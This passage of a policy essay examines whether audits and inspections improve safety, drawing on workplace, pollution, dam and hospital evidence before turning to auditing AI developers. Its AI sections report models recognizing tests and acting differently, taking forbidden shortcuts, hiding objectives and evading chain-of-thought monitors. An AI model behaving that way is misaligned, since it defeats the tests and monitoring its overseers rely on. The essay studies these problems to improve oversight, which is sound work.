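Evidence of a bad process can be more informative than evidence of a good one. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 after takeoff from Portland, and early reports suggested that someone had failed to bolt the panel properly. Fitting bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft. Downer warned against drawing large conclusions from one event, but he thought it supported other accounts of a company whose standards had slipped. A company that gets simple things wrong gives a regulator good reason to doubt how it handles difficult ones, while a good record is only mildly reassuring because even a careful company can overlook a subtle danger.

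Regulators shouldn't accept process evidence as a substitute for a measurement they could have made. Some systems act so rarely that testers can compress years of use into a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and testers can run it ten times a second, about 1.3 years of testing would reach a target that would take over a million years for a flight control system. Someone still has to work out the right answer for each test, which may take longer than running it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measurement won't always be practical, but shows that it is possible in at least one case that matters. He warns that developers who merely follow the standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

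## When checking improves safety

Ordinary workplace injuries are far more common than airliner crashes or platform fires, so researchers can measure whether checks prevent them. The best studies found that checks did prevent some injuries. This makes it hard to argue that audits and inspections are mostly ceremony, although many checks could still achieve nothing.

### Inspecting workplaces at random

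Researchers can't simply compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. Singleton and Li (2017) point out in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) deliberately inspects dangerous industries and sites. Inspected workplaces would therefore look worse than others even if every inspection prevented injuries.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces in the same industries and regions. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries, and the data ran from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, the number of injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no sign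 that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or became more likely to close.

The study was not quite an experiment because the researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn names and had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the random list, and a skipped firm might have ended up in the comparison group. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate in a review with the same title as the study, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

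Another worry is that the researchers counted insurance claims, which a firm can reduce by discouraging workers from filing them. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding them should raise the average cost of the remaining claims. Taken at face value, the results imply that the average cost fell by about 18%, which suggests that fewer people were getting seriously hurt.

A larger federal programme used a lottery to choose workplaces for inspection from those with two to four times the national injury rate. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Over four years, the workplaces chosen had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had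 no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces selected by lottery. Among those it inspected, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. At roughly $3,400 an inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented. The 4% is probably also too low, because OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years.

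*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that an inspection under the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The estimated benefit evidently depends a good deal on how researchers calculate it. The paper also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

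### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reporting, but the plant chose and paid its auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

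Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to move to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

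To test the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of its plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The engineers found that 59% were over it. Since the auditors had reported only 7% as over the limit, they had passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that were breaking it. A regulator applying Bayes' rule to a favourable report could have lowered her estimate of the chance that the plant was breaking the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

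Daily variation in emissions could explain some of the disagreement, but not why 73% of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, just below the limit, when only 19% of the engineers' readings did.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings, and the new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform was not just attracting better auditors. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity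 of about one plant in ten.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody measured the pollution again, and an auditor who faced such checks would still want a reputation for leniency if plants chose whom to hire. The reform didn't end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

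The experiment also dealt with something unusually easy to check, because a second person can measure the smoke from a chimney ten days after the first person did. Nobody can measure the chance of a fire on a gas platform that way.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 272 people, counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Vale needed such a declaration twice a year to keep the dam in operation.

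Vale was a customer of TÜV SÜD, so the engineers who judged Vale's dam had a conflict of interest like that of the Gujarat auditors. Victims' relatives are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas reported in *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) that they cite internal messages from May 2018 in which employees allegedly worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to declare some of its structures stable.

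Accounts differ on what the engineers knew about the dam. Prosecutors in Minas Gerais say that the subsidiary issued a false report although the risks were known. TÜV SÜD told Estado de Minas (*Brumadinho*, 2026) that the dam was stable when the subsidiary made the declarations, and that these met the law and technical standards. It also said that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. The parent company says it took no part in issuing the declarations and argues that nobody has conclusively shown that they caused the collapse.

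The courts have been slow. In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors, together with two municipalities, are claiming more than €600 million. The court is applying Brazilian law and has appointed one expert on that law and another on dam safety. In December 2026 it began hearing three TÜV SÜD engineers about which risks they had identified. iG reports that the court will probably not rule before 2027. In Brazil, 16 former employees of Vale and of TÜV SÜD's subsidiary went on trial in February 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026). They deny the charges.

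The Gujarat reforms would have helped only if the prosecutors are right. In that case, an engineer chosen and paid by the regulator would have had no contract with Vale to protect, and a second engineer could have repeated the stability calculation from the original measurements. But if TÜV SÜD's engineers honestly applied the accepted method and the dam collapsed anyway, the method or the legal standard was inadequate, and changing who paid them would have made no difference.

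In its defence, TÜV SÜD says that public officials inspected the dam in November, two months before it collapsed, and found nothing wrong. A site visit helps only if the visitor can see or measure what is going to fail, and much of what keeps a dam standing is inside it.

The form of the declaration may have mattered too. A Gujarat auditor reported a number and left the regulator to decide on a penalty, whereas an engineer who refused to declare a dam stable would have forced Vale to stop using it. The relatives argue that a refusal would also have led to evacuations and warnings. Such a refusal could have saved many lives, but its consequences also give a client a strong reason to pressure the engineer.

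### Auditing a hospital from within

Hospital staff often have less to gain from hiding problems than a polluting factory does, but they can still learn very little from a badly designed audit. The university hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, gained its second accreditation in 2006, but *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care* reports that a serious failure of care still occurred. The hospital's auditors had been checking whether the preconditions for good care existed. The hospital redesigned the audits to pay more attention to leadership, teamwork and what happened to patients.

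*Effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the new system in eight departments. Trained staff from elsewhere in the hospital interviewed 35 to 55 people on each audit day and reported the problems they found. The head of the department wrote an improvement plan, and auditors returned 15 months after the first visit.

The researchers compared the records of 451 higher-risk patients from before the audits with those of 419 from afterwards. The share who had suffered harm from their care fell from 36.1% to 31.3%, and the share who had suffered preventable harm fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Death rates and staff's ratings of the safety culture did not change significantly either. However, patients reported feeling somewhat safer, and observers on unannounced ward visits found staff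 handling medicines and confidential information more safely.

These results are inconclusive rather than negative. The researchers had planned for a precision of seven percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real five-point fall. They also had no unaudited departments for comparison, and two doctors reviewing the same record agreed only 72% of the time on whether the patient had been harmed.

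Their second article, *Process evaluation of the effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care* (2018), reports that the eight departments planned 81 improvements and had completed 17 of them (21%) when the auditors returned. They had mostly finished the ones about equipment, written protocols and existing quality measures. Reorganizing care between departments and recruiting staff was much harder, and people lacked the time and support to do it. Yet 82% of the staff who answered a survey were positive about the audit, and those interviewed generally thought its findings were relevant and objective, which suggests that the auditors had found real problems but the departments failed to fix many of them.

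Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding how and why audits work*, reviewed 85 papers on hospital audits. They used a "realist" review to study how audits work and in what circumstances, instead of estimating their average effect. They found that audits imposed from outside made staff more interested in improving care, but the rate of improvement levelled off after a couple of years. Audits that doctors and nurses started themselves were more likely to bring lasting change. Staff could also use audit results to raise a problem with their superiors, or to criticize a colleague without seeming rude.

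This seems to contradict the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more honest once the plants lost control over them. The difference is probably in what insiders gain from a false result. A factory manager saves money if nobody knows how much his plant pollutes, while a nurse who counts medication errors on her own ward usually wants an accurate count. If the hospital cut the budget of any ward that reported errors, she would have a reason to hide them, and the hospital would need an outsider to count them.

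### Did safety cases prevent accidents offshore?

No comparable evidence settles whether safety cases have made Britain's offshore installations safer. HSE's estimate that the regime cut the average individual risk by about 70% relied on the operators' own figures. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the law required a safety case for every installation at about the same time.

The reform also changed many things at once. The government planned to nearly triple the regulator's budget, and most of the industry's spending went on hardware. A fall in accidents might therefore be due to better equipment rather than better documents. Gujarat's reform also combined several changes, but its control group let Duflo and colleagues measure their combined effect.

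Choosing which years to compare is also difficult. Several companies told researchers that the Cullen report had changed how they managed safety more than the regulations had. Some of the improvement may therefore have come before the law took effect in 1992, and comparing the years just before and after that date would miss it. A comparison that started with 1988 would overstate the law's effect. Governments tend to reform after a disaster, and the years after an exceptionally bad one usually look better whatever the government does.

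The disasters that matter most are also too rare for counting them to be a good test of reform. Suppose that disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen once every 20 years on average without reform, and that safety cases halve the rate. The chance of having none in 20 years is then 37% without reform and 61% with it. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that safety cases halve the rate or have no effect should be only 62% confident, after 20 years without such a disaster, that the reform had worked.

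Smaller events such as gas leaks happen often enough to show sooner whether checking improves safety. But operators report their own leaks, and a stricter regime may make them report a larger share. A regulator could follow the Gujarat example and send engineers to measure leaks at a random sample of platforms. A country introducing safety cases for the first time could also phase them in, choosing the order of installations by lottery.

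### Conditions for a useful check

These studies suggest five conditions under which a check is more likely to improve safety. Nobody tested the conditions separately, and the evidence for them mostly concerns measurable harms. Some of the conditions are consistent with Power's thesis.

The case that checking improves safety is strongest for direct observation. Power complained in 1994 that auditors were moving away from inspecting work and towards checking an organization's own controls. Inspectors in California visited workplaces, so their success is evidence for the kind of check he thought audits were displacing. Citing California to refute him confuses inspection with audit, though his loose definition of "audit" makes the mistake easy.

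Michael Power's thesis also addresses independence. According to Maltby, he wrote that the audit society "idealizes 'independent validation' without public transparency". Auditors under Gujarat's old system illustrate this, because they worked for separate, licensed firms but still depended on the plants for their income. The Gujarat experiment suggests that regulators should care more about who can hire, pay and dismiss auditors than about whether they are formally separate.

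Rechecking is harder to reconcile with Power's thesis. He described a public that commissions more audits when it is anxious, and he wrote that "audit success or failure is never a public fact". In Gujarat, rechecking made the auditors more honest and showed the regulator how accurate they were. It worked because the engineers measured the pollution again. If they had only read the auditors' files, they would have found many readings just below the limit.

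The effect of penalties also counts against Power, at least partly. He expects people who fear blame to improve their records. Under Gujarat's old system, a plant could satisfy the regulator with a false report, and the pressure mostly changed the paperwork, as he would expect. Once false reports became harder to buy, the threat of penalties led the dirtiest plants to reduce their pollution. But the regulator has to be willing to act on what it learns. Gujarat's industry unsuccessfully asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

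The last condition is feedback, meaning that the findings reach people with the time and authority to act on them. Power allows for this in his later work, where he accepts that a record can turn a vague value into something managers deal with. In Nijmegen the findings reached the right people, who wrote plans and completed about a fifth of them, which the hospital knew only because its auditors went back to check.

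## Auditing AI developers whose systems cannot be directly verified

The engineers who repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat could trust their results because a chimney gives off the same smoke whoever is measuring it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can't always make that assumption. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and programs that do office work or write software, may detect a test and behave differently.

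Developers can't verify a model by reading its program, because nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces the wanted answers, and researchers can't yet predict everything the model will do from those numbers. Auditors therefore rely mostly on tests of the model's behaviour and evidence about the company that built it.

### What tests can and cannot show

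A test can show that a model has a capability, such as finding previously unknown security flaws in programs. If the model fails the test, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

Tests can also support a limit on how often a model makes mistakes. Suppose a model correctly reads 500 invoices drawn at random from those a company receives. The formula used for flight computers then gives 95% confidence that the model misreads fewer than 0.6% of such invoices. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works, but the test invoices must resemble those it will process in use.

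Auditors can also check a log of what a model did against a written rule. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, did this for rules about the order of events, such as a rule that the system must eventually pay every valid invoice. A language model labelled the events in the log, and a separate program checked whether the sequence broke the rule. With the program's help, small models detected violations as well as the most advanced models did alone. A check like this covers only the situations in the log.

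It is much harder to support the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that its developers didn't intend and that the model doesn't reveal. A model with such an aim could behave well in every test and so have the same test record as a model without one.

How much this matters depends on how many tests the model recognizes. Suppose a flaw shows in 1% of the tests that the model doesn't recognize as tests, and never in those it does. If the model recognizes a share $r$ of $n$ tests, the chance that it passes them all is

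$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.99^{\,n(1-r)}$$

A flawed model that recognizes none of 500 tests has only a 0.7% chance of passing them all. That chance rises to 61% if it recognizes 90% of the tests, and to 100% if it recognizes all of them. At 90% recognition, a tester could bring the chance back down to 0.7% by running 5,000 tests, because the model would not recognize 500 of them. If the model recognizes every test, running more tests does not lower its chance of passing.

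### Evidence that models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

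These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. The real conversations also came from public sources, so they may not match what a company's customers type.

Other studies have looked for changes in behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research trained models to follow rules against covert misbehaviour, and the rate of such misbehaviour in tests fell from about 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the researchers found that models misbehaved less when they recognized a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) likewise wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness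 of being tested had already influenced test results.

A small experiment suggests that newer models may react more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task measured its behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

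Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs, but in only 5–24% of real cases.

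The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 23% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. The tests and real cases matched only approximately, but a regulator who automatically marked down good test results would still have been wrong about these six models.

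According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from transcripts of real work inside the company. But Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. Counting the times a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one, because it may do so without mentioning it.

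### When a model's reasoning is harder to monitor

Many models write a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Developers monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour, and researchers read them to find out whether a model is treating a task as a test. Both uses depend on the steps reflecting what produces the answer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

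The finding came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. A model can be both better behaved and harder to monitor. But the evidence that Astra behaves better comes partly from behavioural tests, and researchers are now less able to tell whether the model recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI said the results highlighted the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

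The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that being able to observe a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other companies might go further with designs that make models' reasoning less legible, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

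### The audit gap and fragile assurance

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence of things that tests can't establish. They call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is of a kind that doesn't support the claim.

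They define the "audit gap" as the distance between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent checkers can get. Unlike accountants' expectation gap, it doesn't depend on what the public believes. Seth and Sankarapu rank access in five steps:

- questioning the model and observing its answers (behavioural access);
- reading documents about it;
- seeing some of its internal workings (grey-box access);
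- examining all of it, including its training (white-box access);
- inspecting it with the powers of a state.

They then coded 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. For each, they asked what it requires, what would have to be true of a model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence it accepts and what access that evidence depends on. A green rating means outsiders can routinely verify the claims, amber means they could do so partly or under special access arrangements, and red means they would need access that independent checkers don't have at scale.

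Sixteen of the 21 were rated amber and three red, while a United Nations resolution received no colour. Only Singapore's testing scheme was rated partly green, because it mostly covers matters that tests can settle, such as how well a system handles specified inputs.

The coding is too weak to rank particular laws. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They recorded the same kinds of access for California's SB-53 and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, both of which cover the most powerful models, yet coded the first red and the second amber. They report four red entries in their text but show three in their table. They also coded the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy amber without recording any access level for it.

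The colours don't follow from the paper's definition of a gap either. Eight of the amber entries assume only behavioural access, which outside evaluators already have, so under that definition they should have no gap. The colours seem to reflect how hard the underlying safety claim is to verify, which is useful to know but is a different measurement.

Seth and Sankarapu also concede that some of the gap may be deliberate. A regulator who knows that nobody can prove a model has no hidden objective may sensibly ask for documented risk management instead. Their main argument still holds despite these problems, because it rests on the point that an honest model and a successfully deceptive one produce identical test records. They don't object to behavioural tests of bias, robustness or whether a model has a capability.

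### Four levels of assurance

One response to weak tests is to examine the developer more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable systems. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

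| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Questioning several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal workings; training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
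| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; power to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

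Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable. They thought the two highest levels needed more research and might be ready during 2027 if major investment began soon. Their cost estimates are rough. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and would gain work from the proposal.

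The levels mainly describe how well an auditor can rule out mistakes and deception by the company. An honest company can still be wrong about its model. Even AAL-3, which includes research on the models' internal workings, leaves uncertainties, including unknown weaknesses in the best available methods of making models behave as intended.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise", and that auditors are prone to examining what is easiest to assess instead of what is most dangerous. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. An audit's conclusions should lapse when the system changes, unlike the entry in the platform's hazard log, which stayed "closed" while the pipes rusted. They also propose independent studies of audit quality, ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the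 companies, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

These remedies resemble the reforms that worked in Gujarat. But as in Gujarat, a body that audits the auditors will help only if it repeats some of their tests.

### Applying the process inference to AI

To judge a system's safety by how it was developed, a regulator needs to know that the developers followed their process, that the process works, and that the new system resembles earlier ones. An AI developer can give good evidence for the first, but much less for the other two.

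An AAL-2 auditor can check whether a developer followed its process by repeating a sample of its tests, reading its release decisions and asking staff how they make those decisions in practice. These checks require adequate records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), which draws on Power and Pentland to explain what auditing involves, reports that developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming because the industry moves so fast.

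The evidence that the process works is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that worked on its own for long periods and behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests "had not captured" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*). OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It then paused access and built new tests from what had gone wrong. OpenAI says that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

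This supports the claim that the process removes some faults. As with flight software, that is much weaker than the claim that hardly any dangerous faults remain. AI developers also lack the feedback that aircraft manufacturers get from crashes, because a model with a hidden objective shows no sign of it before acting on it. A company could therefore repeat the same process for years without learning whether it prevents hidden objectives.

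The weakest premise is that a new model resembles the last one. Airliner designs change slowly, whereas AI developers release new generations within months. A new model may differ in the properties that made the old evidence useful. Astra, for example, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The system around a model can change even faster. Brundage and colleagues point out that giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can alter its risks after an audit.

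The premise is more plausible for narrow claims. If ten successive models have read invoices accurately, and the invoices haven't changed, their record is reasonable evidence that the eleventh will read them accurately too, but little evidence of whether it is concealing an objective.

### Does auditing the company only move the uncertainty?

One argument for auditing the whole company is that it decides which models to test, how hard to test them and whether to release them. An auditor who examines only the public product may miss a riskier model that staff use internally, or a customer's version with fewer safeguards. For example, OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during limited internal use, and an audit of the company's public products would not have found the misbehavior.

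A pilot review at OpenAI shows that inside access can reveal faults. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from the non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood Research had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Because the reviewers examined the monitoring system itself, they produced property evidence as well as process evidence.

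The review also had some of the usual limits of an audit. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

The case against relying on such audits is that they can replace doubt about the model with confidence in people who don't understand it well enough either. The 500 tests show when this happens. Suppose sound models always pass, and a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the flaw and a 20% chance that the company would report a pass whatever the tests found. An audit of the company then removes all her doubt about its reporting.

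| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance of a flaw after a reported pass, no audit | Chance of a flaw after a reported pass, with audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the model recognizes no tests, the audit cuts the remaining risk to about a thirtieth. If it recognizes 90% of them, the audit makes little difference, because even an honestly reported result is not very informative. Auditing the company therefore makes good tests more valuable but can't replace them.

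The calculation is a little unfair to auditors, who can do more than confirm that tests took place. They can ask whether the company measured how many tests its model recognized as tests, and whether anyone compared the results with the model's behaviour in real use. If the company hasn't done either, they can say that its test results don't support its claim.

Auditors can also ask the company to argue that its monitors and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model had a hidden objective, rather than that the model has none. Testers can attack those safeguards, as the reviewers at OpenAI in effect did. This is the more promising use of an organizational audit, but the company's argument becomes weaker if it relies on monitoring the model's reasoning and that reasoning becomes less informative.

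### What interpretability can add now

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. In principle, this could distinguish two models that give identical answers for different reasons, which no behavioural test can do.

Seth and Sankarapu describe an encouraging result from a blind exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with interpretability tools did clearly better than a team denied access to data. Because the teams differed in access as well as tools, the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

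They also cite a study of linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios involving concealment, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for routine use. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest answers.

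In that study, the researchers knew which answers were deceptive, so they could measure how well the probes worked. Nobody has labeled examples like these for an unknown objective in a new model. If a probe finds nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or it may represent the objective in a way the probe can't detect. Models also store many concepts in overlapping patterns, which makes any single pattern hard to interpret. Some more ambitious methods have performed worse than simple probes.

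Auditors can currently use interpretability to find reasons to investigate a model, but not to certify that it has no hidden objective. Most outside auditors also lack the access needed to use it. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer would support one precise claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent checker would repeat all three and publish the result even if unfavourable. They think secure computing facilities can already handle some of this work on small and medium-sized models, but not yet all of it on the largest. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

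## What the theories predict for AI assurance documents

The European Union and California already require leading AI companies to produce written evidence of safety, even though interpretability is still immature. The companies have also voluntarily promised more such evidence. Most of the documents are less than two years old, so we can use theories based on hospitals, schools and company accounts to make predictions about them while much of the outcome is still unknown.

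### What developers must write and what they have promised

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign the code write a safety framework explaining how they judge and limit risks, and they write a report on each model before putting it on the market. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

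California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu complain that SB 53 kept the safety claims of an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped its outside safety checks. They say it also dropped civil penalties, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

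New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

The voluntary promises go further in some respects. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

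OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system, but OpenAI wanted them earlier because a model can do damage before it is released.

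Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would track whether models recognize tests, set a level that blocks further progress, and keep unalterable records of AI agents' actions. The guidelines do not cover a model's use inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the safety case and the response to any incident would count in the responsible managers' performance reviews.

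### Six predictions

The theories of Power, Meyer and Rowan, Wijen and the researchers who followed them imply six predictions about AI assurance documents, though none of these researchers wrote about such documents. Each prediction is given with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Mechanism | What an observer would see | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws check processes more than systems | Regulators can read records but cannot verify everything a model might do | Duties that call mainly for frameworks, reports and records | Laws that make release depend on an independent measurement of the model |
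| Claims drift toward what developers can count | A number is cheaper to check than a judgement | Firm rules for measurable risks and loose ones for the rest | Equally firm rules for risks that have no agreed measure |
| Conduct departs from frameworks where inspection is weak | The document wins approval whether or not anyone follows it | Surprise checks that find more departures in areas nobody inspects | Similar compliance in inspected and uninspected areas |
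| Enforcement closes that gap but not the gap to safety | Inspectors reward the required procedure even if it doesn't work | Compliance that rises while serious incidents continue at the same rate | Fewer incidents as compliance rises, with similar models and honest reporting |
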